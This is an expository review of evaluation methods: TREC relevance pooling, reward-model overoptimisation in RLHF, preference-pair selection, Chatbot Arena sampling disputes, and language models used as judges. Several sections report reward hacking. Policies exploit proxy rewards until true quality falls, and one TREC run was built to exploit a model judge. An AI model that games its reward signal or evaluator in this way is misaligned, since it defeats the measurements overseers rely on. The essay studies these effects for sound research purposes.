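In an ordinary pool, assessors judge every document above the cut-off and none below it. Weighting can't correct for documents that had no chance of being judged, just as it can't correct for search results that users never see. The remedy is to judge a random sample of documents from further down the rankings, each chosen with a known probability, and then count each relevant document as one over its probability. This is inverse propensity scoring, except that the researcher sets the propensities instead of estimating them.

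Suppose assessors judge all of the 100 highest-ranked documents for a topic and find 30 relevant. They also judge a random tenth of the next 1,000 and find 5 relevant. Each of those 5 counts as 10, so the estimated total is 30 + 50 = 80. The sample requires only 100 judgments and reaches much deeper than a pool could, but the estimate is imprecise because the next 1,000 documents could plausibly contain anywhere from about 20 to 110 relevant ones.

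Averaging over topics reduces this error. Buckley and colleagues cite work by Aslam and others showing that a random sample of 10 to 20 percent of a pool can estimate mean average precision accurately. But a sample drawn only from the pool can't correct for documents the pool missed. Assessors for TREC's 2006 terabyte track, which tested search on very large collections, therefore judged both a pool and a deep random sample. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) describes this as a way to measure how sparse and how biased the judgments were.

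Voorhees concludes in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that sampling is fair but may make collections less reusable, and that its accuracy varies widely with the exact design. A sample designed to estimate one score may also be poor for estimating another.

### Measures that ignore unjudged documents

Another option is to delete unjudged documents from each ranking before scoring it. In the textile example, deleting document 5 leaves system C with documents 1 and 2 at the top, so its average precision rises from 0.58 to 1.00. That score is right if document 5 is relevant, but C would get the same score if document 5 were irrelevant. Deleting unjudged documents, rather than counting them as not relevant, avoids penalizing a system for finding new relevant documents, but the system may also not be penalized for returning irrelevant ones.

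*Corpus Subsampling*, by Fröbe, Parry and colleagues, cites evidence that both practices often give considerably wrong estimates of a new system's effectiveness. Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on how many of the system's unjudged documents are relevant, which the researcher doesn't know.

Bpref, a measure Buckley and Voorhees introduced in 2004, also uses only judged documents. It lowers a system's score when documents judged not relevant appear above documents judged relevant. It works well when the judged documents are a fair sample, but it can't correct for a biased one. On the two large web collections, bpref and mean average precision ranked systems almost identically. Both measures relied on the same judgments, so their agreement couldn't reveal which kinds of relevant document were missing, although it at first seemed to show that the pools were sound.

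### Choosing which documents to judge

Some documents are much more useful than others for comparing two systems. If both systems rank a document third, judging it won't separate them. Carterette and Allan (2005), in *Incremental Test Collections*, therefore start by giving each document the weight

|1 ÷ (rank in system 1) − 1 ÷ (rank in system 2)|

A document that one system ranks first and the other ranks fiftieth has a weight of 0.98, so assessors judge it early. The weights change as assessors find relevant documents, and they stop judging once the worse system is unlikely to catch up.

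Carterette and Allan simulated this method on pairs of old TREC runs. With 59 judgments, just over one per topic, it detected 82 percent of the significant differences. When it reported a significant difference, it correctly identified the better run 93 percent of the time, though its false alarm rate was about 16 percent. When ranking a whole set of systems, it reached a tau of 0.9 with 95 percent fewer judgments than NIST had made. Judgments chosen to distinguish existing systems may not help much in evaluating new ones, so the method collects more judgments whenever someone builds a new system.

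Other methods are designed to find as many relevant documents as possible. Move-to-front pooling takes the next document from whichever run has just produced a relevant one, and lowers a run's priority when it produces a nonrelevant one. Buckley and colleagues calculated that, with the judging effort of a depth-50 pool, this method would find 79 percent of the relevant documents in the official pool. With the effort of a depth-100 pool, it could reach a depth of about 200, which is still not deep enough for the largest collections.

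Bandit methods are more general versions that treat runs like slot machines with unknown payouts. Voorhees (2018), in *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques*, found that they can be unfair even to runs that contribute documents. One topic had 324 relevant documents, and a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. The method kept selecting documents from that run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents in the set.

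*Building Reusable Test Collections* also compares a bandit method with random sampling, using about 300 judgments per topic for each. The table shows how closely each reproduced the ranking from the full judgments:

| Method | Score | Kendall's tau | Largest drop for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Mean average precision | 0.980 | 2 places |
| Bandit | Precision in the top ten | 0.937 | 11 places |
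| Sampling | Mean average precision | 0.961 | 7 places |
| Sampling | Precision in the top ten | 0.999 | 1 place |

Neither method is better on both scores. Voorhees concludes that a collection needs an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest possible set. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) similarly found that judging more relevant documents didn't always make it easier to tell systems apart. Its results were more encouraging for selection methods that need fewer judgments, which showed no particular bias against runs outside the TREC-8 pools. But TREC-8 is unusually well judged, so this may not hold for newer collections.

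### Filling gaps afterwards

The most direct correction is to judge the unjudged documents that a new system finds. TREC-COVID did this in rounds. When Voorhees rescored the first round's runs with the second round's judgments added, tau between the old and new rankings by mean average precision was 0.95, but one run moved 19 places. The ranking from the shallow first-round pools was good overall but unreliable for some individual systems.

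Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tested how much skipping this step harms the evaluation of modern systems. They grouped 11 systems into six families, for example by putting systems built on the same neural model together. They then counted the documents that only one family had found as not relevant, as in the leave-out-uniques test. This reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on TREC-COVID, 8 on a set of finance questions, 1 on a set of financial documents and none on a set of general questions.

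Judging the missing documents removed all 19 errors, but this was presumably inevitable, because errors were counted by comparison with the ranking that included those judgments. The more useful result may be that pooling needed about 66 percent fewer judgments than evaluating each system separately, because the systems returned many of the same documents.

A researcher who judges only the documents from their own new system can create a different bias, because other systems outside the pool still get no credit for the relevant documents that only they find. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin included 52 old runs in their new pools partly to avoid this. They also needed new assessors, because the original ones were unavailable after twenty years. The new assessors first read the old judgments to learn how the original assessors had interpreted each topic, but some inconsistency was probably unavoidable.

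Gaps are common in current benchmarks. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) found that, across 25 systems, an average of 17.1 percent of the top ten results were relevant passages that the original benchmarks left unlabelled. The figure was higher for some recent systems and for systems that rewrite queries or reorder results, so the gaps tend to hide the progress that a benchmark should measure. Hiring assessors for every new system is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to fill the gaps. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) examines this approach.

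### Too many relevant documents

In 2021 the TREC Deep Learning track moved to a passage collection nearly 16 times larger than before and a document collection nearly four times larger. Assessors judged the top ten results from each run, then documents chosen by software that learned from their earlier judgments. This process had worked in the previous two years. But in 2021, Voorhees reports in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, more than half of the judged documents were relevant on 40 of the 57 topics. The budget ran out while assessors were still finding relevant documents easily, so many others probably went unjudged.

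Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too Many Relevants*, conclude that the collection can't be used to evaluate new systems fairly. Measures that depend on recall are unreliable even for the systems that contributed, because nobody knows how many relevant documents there are. Measures that use only the top results don't distinguish well between systems, because if a topic has 500 relevant documents, most systems can fill their top ten with them and get a perfect score. The leave-out-uniques test doesn't help, because it relies on the same scores.

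*Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers changed the process for 2022. They chose queries that they expected to be harder, judged only one passage from each group of near-duplicates, and stopped judging whole documents separately. Before accepting a topic, assessors read up to 100 passages and discarded the topic if at least half were relevant or none were. For the remaining topics, the software suggested passages in batches of 25. A topic qualified once assessors had judged at least 150 passages and found more than three relevant, but less than 40 percent of the total.

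This left 76 topics, and the organisers were more confident that others could reuse the collection. But this approach leaves out topics with many good answers, which are common in web search. Buckley and colleagues had warned in 2007 that results from deliberately narrow topics may not apply to search in general. *Too Many Relevants* suggests, as a provisional strategy, defining "relevant" to cover only the documents a good system should rank highly. This stricter definition would keep the broad topics but reduce the number of documents that count as relevant.

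The pools for *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a multilingual collection, include at least the top 20 documents from every contributing run. The collection's main score, nDCG over the first 20 results, therefore uses only judged documents for those runs, but a later system's top 20 may include documents that nobody judged.

For the largest collections, even running a new system is difficult. ClueWeb22 has ten billion documents, and Fröbe and colleagues cite an estimate that indexing about 500 million documents with an efficient neural system takes 71 days on one graphics processor. They propose searching a much smaller set, the top 100 to 1,000 results from each run that contributed to the pool. This reduces one collection from a billion documents to about 300,000 and keeps many plausible but wrong results, which make a harder test than random documents would. In simulations that left out one group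 at a time, the smaller sets gave reliable estimates. But they contain only documents that earlier systems found, so a new system can't gain by finding relevant documents that all the others missed.

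## Which responses are put up for comparison

Preference datasets, like search pools, leave some items unjudged. Search evaluation counts an unjudged document as not relevant, which can only lower a system's score, whereas a reward model extrapolates from its training data to score any response, including kinds that no annotator has compared, and that score can be too high or too low.

A guess that is too low does much the same harm as a zero in search, because a good response goes unrewarded. A guess that is too high is more dangerous, because policy training makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not they deserve their scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt:

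| Response | How often the model produces it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward depends partly on quality and partly on an irrelevant feature that is strongest in response 3. If a developer samples pairs from this model, the better response gets the higher reward in 92 percent of the pairs that differ, so the reward model looks good. If the developer instead generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises from 0.74 with one response to 0.84 with the best of four. With the best of 100 it falls to 0.47, because the 100 usually include response 3, which always gets the highest reward.

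Errors in the reward don't always cause such a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score doesn't change which response is chosen. The harm comes from errors that favour the responses optimisation selects.

### Overoptimisation since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the annotators' place. Its labels trained smaller "proxy" reward models, and the researchers then optimised responses against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they chose the best of n responses, the gold score followed the formula

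gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. More labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but proxies with fewer than about 2,000 labels learned almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in direct preference optimisation and related methods.

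The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how the number of labels affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. A developer with few labels should therefore keep the policy close to the original model. Labels also have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 percent.

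To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. With their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57 percent. Plain log M fitted almost as well. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They haven't yet tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy.

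Their proof also suggests a sensible default for unseen responses. In the theoretical model, the comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, so the ideal proxy gives all of them the average score. This is higher than the zero that search evaluation gives unjudged documents, but it does not push a policy towards unseen responses. Real reward models have to extrapolate because almost every response a policy writes is new.

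Overoptimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached a gold score of 31.2 percent on a different medical test after about 240 steps. The proxy score kept rising, to 72 percent, but by step 600 the gold score had fallen.

But a reward can also remain reliable on responses from a new model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a reward using answers from four models, froze it, and trained a fifth model against it. The average reward never exceeded the fifth model's true accuracy, measured against an answer key. This is encouraging, but the model was small, and requests for advice have no answer key.

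### How developers choose pairs

Developers make pairs in several ways, and each leaves different gaps:

| Source of the pair | Advantage | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled twice | Matches what the policy writes at the start | Both responses may share the same faults and viewpoint |
| Several models | More variety in style and ability | Kinds of response that none of the models writes |
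| A high-rated response against a low-rated one | Clear labels | Close choices between good responses |
| One prompt with an instruction and one without | Software can supply the label | Qualities other than following that instruction |
| The latest version of the policy | Covers what training now favours | Out of date once training continues |

Lambert illustrates the fourth method with a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters. The developer runs the prompt with and without the lowercase rule, and the response that follows the rule counts as the preferred one. Companies also compare versions of their own products, as when ChatGPT showed users responses from two test models side by side.

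The last method addresses a weakness of the first. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that responses from the initial model mostly deserve low rewards, so a reward model trained on them becomes less reliable as the policy improves. The reward model has little basis for ranking the improved policy's responses, which are better than nearly all its training examples.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides evidence that the match between reward model and policy matters. Reward models that were poorly matched to the policy or had learned from different prompts did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several responses, but lagged when used for reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that the original model's responses stay close to familiar text, while reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses further from it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly found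 that higher accuracy on familiar data did not always lead to a better policy, though it offers the change in the policy's responses only as a possible explanation.

### Candidates that are too alike

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, annotators who want a religious one can only pick the reply they dislike least. Adding more annotators won't help, because they won't see a religious reply either.

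Zhang, Milli and colleagues investigated how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two responses reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's ordinary reply. The values came from the World Values Survey, which contrasts traditional with secular values, and concern for security ("survival") with concern for personal freedom ("self-expression").

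People's choices varied widely in every country. The 21 language models tested in English nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. This figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary model reply, and so gave less weight to people who liked what models already write.

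Sampling more randomly didn't solve the problem, since different words can express the same values. What worked was asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The table shows how often a set of four included at least one response with the given values:

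| Values | Sampled separately | Written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

They then tested whether a model could learn these preferences. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and had GPT-4o choose the response that best matched a given set of values. When the candidates were PRISM's original responses from 21 models, training barely changed the policy, which beat its untrained version about half the time. With diverse candidates from a single model, the trained policy won about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

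GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the trained policies, so the policies may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels values as traditional or secular. But it played the same roles for every set of candidates, so this can't easily explain why the diverse sets worked so much better. The experiment shows that the choice of candidates can determine whether a preference can be learned at all, but not that users would be happier with the resulting models.

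The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also study disagreement among annotators.

Deliberately diversifying responses broadens preference data much as manual searches broadened TREC's pools, and it takes less work because a developer only has to change the prompt. But the developer has to know which differences matter, because asking for diverse values won't necessarily produce different levels of detail or different ways to solve a programming problem. A reward model also learns little about small differences between good responses from very different candidates, so a dataset needs pairs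 of similar responses as well as pairs of very different ones. Including an ordinary response in each set, as Community Alignment does, is a good compromise.

### Unequal sampling on Chatbot Arena

Operators of public leaderboards also have to decide which models to compare. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 percent of comparisons, while the highest rate for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

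Unequal sampling doesn't by itself make the scores unfair. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, giving a model ten times as many votes cuts the standard error of its score to about a third but doesn't raise the score. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it deliberately showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is reasonable for a product, but it adds votes to scores that may already be precise. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the pairs that would reduce uncertainty most, much as Carterette and Allan chose documents to judge.

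Private testing is a more serious problem. Companies could test several versions of a model and publish only one score, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 identical models each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high by luck alone. The researchers showed the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

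LMArena replied that the two scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the error. LMArena's stronger argument is that votes cast after release reduce the effect of lucky early votes. It estimated that the advantage was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank towards zero as votes accumulated. It also said that any company could test privately and that finding the best version was a legitimate use of the site. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, it promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

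The two sides also disagreed about how much data open models received. LMArena put the open models' share at 40.9 percent and accused the critics of reporting only 8.8 percent. The critics' paper gives 29.7 percent for models with downloadable weights and 8.9 percent for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Retiring models can distort rankings even if sampling is otherwise fair. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing on LMArena, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Users' prompts changed over the same period, with fewer in English and more about mathematics and code. In a simulation with four models, retiring one before the shift in prompts changed the ranking of the other three. Bradley-Terry ranking also requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the models, just as click models require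 swaps that connect all the ranks. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, but marking them wouldn't update their old comparisons.

Access to the site's data may help companies too. When the critics raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on prompts taken from the site rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that a language model had picked the winners on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result didn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

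### A leave-one-model-out test

TREC's leave-out-uniques test estimates how a search system would have scored if it had arrived after the judging. A similar test could estimate how a reward model treats responses from a language model it has never seen. For a dataset with responses from ten models, the steps would be:

1. Choose one model, X, and set aside some human-labelled pairs that include its responses.
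2. Train a reward model on all the other pairs.
3. Train a second reward model without any of X's pairs.
4. Train a third after removing the same number of pairs at random, to separate the effect of losing X from the effect of having less data.
5. Compare all three with the human labels on the pairs set aside, then repeat for each of the other models.

Suppose people prefer X's response in 50 percent of the test pairs. The full reward model predicts 51 percent, the one trained without X predicts 58 percent, and the one trained with random pairs removed predicts 52 percent. Leaving X out therefore raises X's predicted win rate by about 6 percentage points compared with removing random pairs. Accuracy alone might not reveal this, since a reward model that overrates X and one that underrates it may get the same number of pairs right.

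Search experience suggests two refinements. The developer should leave out whole families of related models, as search researchers leave out all of a group's runs. The developer should also report the largest error as well as the average, because the average alone hid the AQUAINT problem. For reward models, people should also separately judge the responses from X that the reward model scores highest, because policy training makes such responses more common.

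The full test would leave out each response-generating model in turn and compare the resulting reward model with one trained on that model's responses. Nobody seems to have published this test, but several experiments come close. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on answers from Llama 3 8B, a different source of responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used four models for adjustment and a fifth for testing. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) used translated and artificially altered text instead of responses from a new model.

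A good result would still leave two risks. As in search, the test will miss any gap that all ten models share. Also, a policy, unlike model X, is trained to score highly on this reward model. A reward model that fails the test is probably unsafe to optimise against, but one that passes could still fail during training. Testing the reward model on responses from later stages of policy training would be a harder and more relevant check.

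### Sampling records and fresh labels

Search researchers can correct for unequal sampling if they know each document's chance of being judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the corresponding probabilities for prompts and responses are often unknown. A developer could easily record some of them, such as how often the software chose each model and kind of prompt.

Suppose coding makes up 80 percent of the comparisons but only 20 percent of real use. Model A wins 70 percent of coding comparisons and 40 percent of the rest, so its raw win rate is 64 percent. If we weight each coding comparison by 0.25 and each of the others by 4 to match real use, the win rate falls to 46 percent, which is what users would experience.

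Weighting by recorded probabilities works for broad categories of response, but individual responses have such small probabilities that the weights would be unusable. Weighting also can't help with kinds of response that never appear. Recorded probabilities are therefore most useful for leaderboards and for estimating average preferences, and much less useful against overoptimisation.

Collecting new labels as the policy changes deals with overoptimisation more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with small models. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a larger gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and policy.

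After one round, pushing the policy far from the original model made its gold score fall below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at that distance. The best method trained the reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

Keeping every round's labels also gave the reward model four times as much data, so part of its advantage came from quantity. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts still did much better than the first round's model, which suggests that fresh responses help even without more data. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues used simulated labels, so the number of worthwhile rounds may differ when people do the labelling.

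A developer needs fewer labels if the pairs chosen for comparison are the most informative ones. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) takes responses from many language models and selects the pairs on which reward models disagree most. Such pairs are also good candidates for human judgment during training, but reward models trained on similar data may all overrate the same response, and selecting by disagreement would miss that error.

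TREC-COVID also added judgments in rounds, but its documents didn't change in response to earlier judgments. Training on preference labels changes the policy, so each round can create responses that the latest labels don't cover. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from other checks, and testing the policy independently of the reward model used to train it. The developer should save part of the labelling budget for the final policy, since people have not yet compared any of its responses.

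## Language models as assessors

Language models can label every document that a new search system finds, or every response that a changing policy generates, which people can't do. They now do much of this labeling because they are so cheap. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 re-judge the entire pool from one TREC track. Judging nearly 11,000 passages cost $112, or about a cent each, compared with 25 cents for a crowd worker's judgment on a similar task.

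A relevance judge reads a query, a passage and a definition of each grade, then returns a number, while a preference judge reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an influential version of preference judging in which a model chooses the less harmful response according to a written principle, and the reward model is then trained on those choices. Other developers ask a model for ratings and turn them into pairs, as with UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4.

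Judging relevance is a narrower task than judging preference. A relevance assessor decides whether a passage helps with the query, and the passage's style should hardly matter. A preference judge also has to weigh accuracy, tone and length, so a model's own biases can affect its labels more.

### Prompts tuned to real searchers

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has used language models for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how the company chose its prompts. Real searchers marked results for their own queries as good, neutral or bad, which gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. The team then looked for the prompt whose grades agreed best with these pairs. The table compares each kind of labeller with Bing's typical crowd workers:

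| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One twentieth |

The model's agreement with TREC's assessors depended on the prompt, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts on 3,000 judgments from a 2004 TREC collection. Asking for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the final grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking the model to imitate five raters lowered it by 0.13. Rewordings of the best prompt produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, for no obvious reason. For comparison, two groups of trained assessors had reached 0.52 on other TREC documents.

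A developer therefore needs trusted human labels just to choose a prompt. The choice seems to carry over to new documents of the same kind. Thomas and colleagues split their sample in half 1,000 times, and the prompt that did best on one half always beat the plainest prompt on the other half.

### Four procedures at TREC

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested model judges during a live evaluation. The setting was TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and writes an answer from them. The judge was UMBRELA, an open-source copy of Bing's method that runs on GPT-4o. It judged every topic by itself, and NIST's assessors judged three separate groups of topics in different ways. The table shows how closely UMBRELA's ranking of 77 runs matched the assessors' ranking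 on the same topics:

| What the assessors did | Topics | Kendall's tau (nDCG, top 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole pool | 27 | 0.890 |
| Judged only passages that UMBRELA hadn't rejected | 29 | 0.885 |
| Corrected UMBRELA's grades, without seeing the passages it had rejected | 30 | 0.867 |

The first figure is about as high as the agreement between rankings based on two people's judgments. On single topics, tau averaged only 0.55, so the result depends on averaging over topics, as it does when people disagree.

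Filtering out rejected passages cut the assessors' reading by about 40 percent. But neither mixed procedure seemed to agree with fully manual judging more closely than UMBRELA alone did, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the human help had no obvious benefit. That conclusion is weaker than the main result because each procedure covered different topics.

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. Of the passages it graded perfect, assessors who judged the whole pool also graded 263 perfect and graded 384 one level lower. For a topic about disposing of electronic devices, it gave a perfect grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor rejected. Assessors also made odd choices. One gave a perfect grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast".

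### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced the GPT-4 models used in both experiments. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used five of the newer models together, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again found close agreement on the overall ranking and much more variation on individual topics.

In the track's published scores, the assessors' and the models' judgments produced the same top ten runs, with the same runs in first and second place. But tau within those ten was 0.51. The assessors had judged only 22 topics, and their scores for the ten runs were within 0.07 of each other, so chance could explain many of the differences in order.

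Agreement also depends on the measure. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), model and human judgments on Portuguese collections ranked systems similarly by nDCG, but not by precision or recall in the top ten. High raw agreement can also mislead, as it can between two people. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), a model judge matched human labels 86.7 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.50.

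### The dispute over replacing assessors

Supporters of model judges point to these rankings and to the low cost. Consistency is another advantage. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites large experiments in which models often agreed with themselves more than people did. However, a model can make the same error consistently, and critics worry most about errors that favour particular systems.

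Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the 2024 TREC results. They first looked at smaller groups of top systems, then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its own results:

| Systems | Tau with human judgments | Tau if every system uses the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
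| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

In the simulation, twelve systems scored above 0.95 when UMBRELA judged them and only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. Clarke's team had also entered a real run designed to exploit the judge. To build it, the team pooled results from 15 preliminary runs, then had GPT-4o grade the results and compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under the human assessors'.

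The best objection to the first column is that nobody knows how well a second person would have done, because Upadhyay and colleagues couldn't afford to have two people judge the same topics. The order of closely matched systems is also unstable whoever judges them. In the simulation, reordering results with UMBRELA consistently improved systems' scores from human assessors too. Building a system on UMBRELA therefore produced real gains, but UMBRELA could no longer be used to measure those gains or tell which system had gained most.

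*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes a more basic objection, although Soboroff also worked on the 2024 TREC study. Deciding whether a document is relevant is what a search system does, so a model judge is another search system. When its judgments are the answer key, no system can score higher than the judge, and a better system loses marks wherever the two differ. Human judgments also limit scores in this way, but Soboroff regards human performance as the right goal. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests the idea that judges and search systems do the same task from the other direction, by using ranking models as judges.

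A small calculation shows when this ceiling does harm. Suppose a judge is right about 90 percent of documents, and a new system is right about 95 percent. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

of documents. An exact copy of the judge would score 1.00 despite being less accurate, which is Soboroff's point. But a system that is right 85 percent of the time, also with independent mistakes, would score 0.78. The judge therefore ranks these two systems correctly, even though one of them is better than the judge. What breaks the ranking is a system that shares the judge's mistakes, and this becomes more likely as more systems use the same few language models.

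Faggioli and colleagues consider two ways to keep a judge ahead of the systems it grades. The judge could be too expensive to use in a live search engine, or it could have information that the systems lack. But they note that a system could run an expensive judge on just a few top results, and could also collect any information that the judge gets automatically, which leaves information from people. Soboroff accepts a judge trained on human judgments for the test topics, since the systems haven't seen those judgments. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) supports this kind of specialised judge.

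### Measured self-preference

A judge could favour systems like itself in two ways, by preferring the rankings that other models produce or by preferring text that models have written. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested both. For the first, they compared real rankers with artificial rankings made from TREC's human labels. The table shows some of their nDCG scores on the 2019 Deep Learning track:

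| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Ranker using FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Best possible order by human labels | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| The same order with two good and two bad passages swapped | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The best possible ordering of search results scores higher than every real ranker when humans judge relevance, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored it below every ranker that used a language model. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias.

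Their results could have another explanation. BM25 doesn't use a language model, yet its score rose by as much as the others' did. The artificial order was also tailored to one set of human labels, so a second person would probably have given it a lower score too. And real rankers often return passages that are nearly relevant, which a lenient judge is more likely to accept than the plainly irrelevant passages that the swaps moved to the top. The experiment is good evidence that a model judge can reverse a human ranking, but weaker evidence that it does so because it favors rankers that use language models.

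The second test found no self-preference. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly lower grades.

Preference judging seems more exposed to this bias, because style is part of what the judge compares. Balog and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models favoured text from the same underlying model. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 percent higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers had too little data to be sure that this was self-preference, since the judges also favoured some other models. All three judges are old, so a developer should measure the effect again for any current judge.

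### When the judge's taste becomes the target

A policy trained on a model judge's labels learns to write what that judge rates highly, just as a policy trained on human labels learns the biases its annotators share. The same thing can happen to a search ranker trained on model labels. Bing trained its ranker this way and reports about six months' worth of improvement in one step, though Thomas and colleagues don't explain how they measured it.

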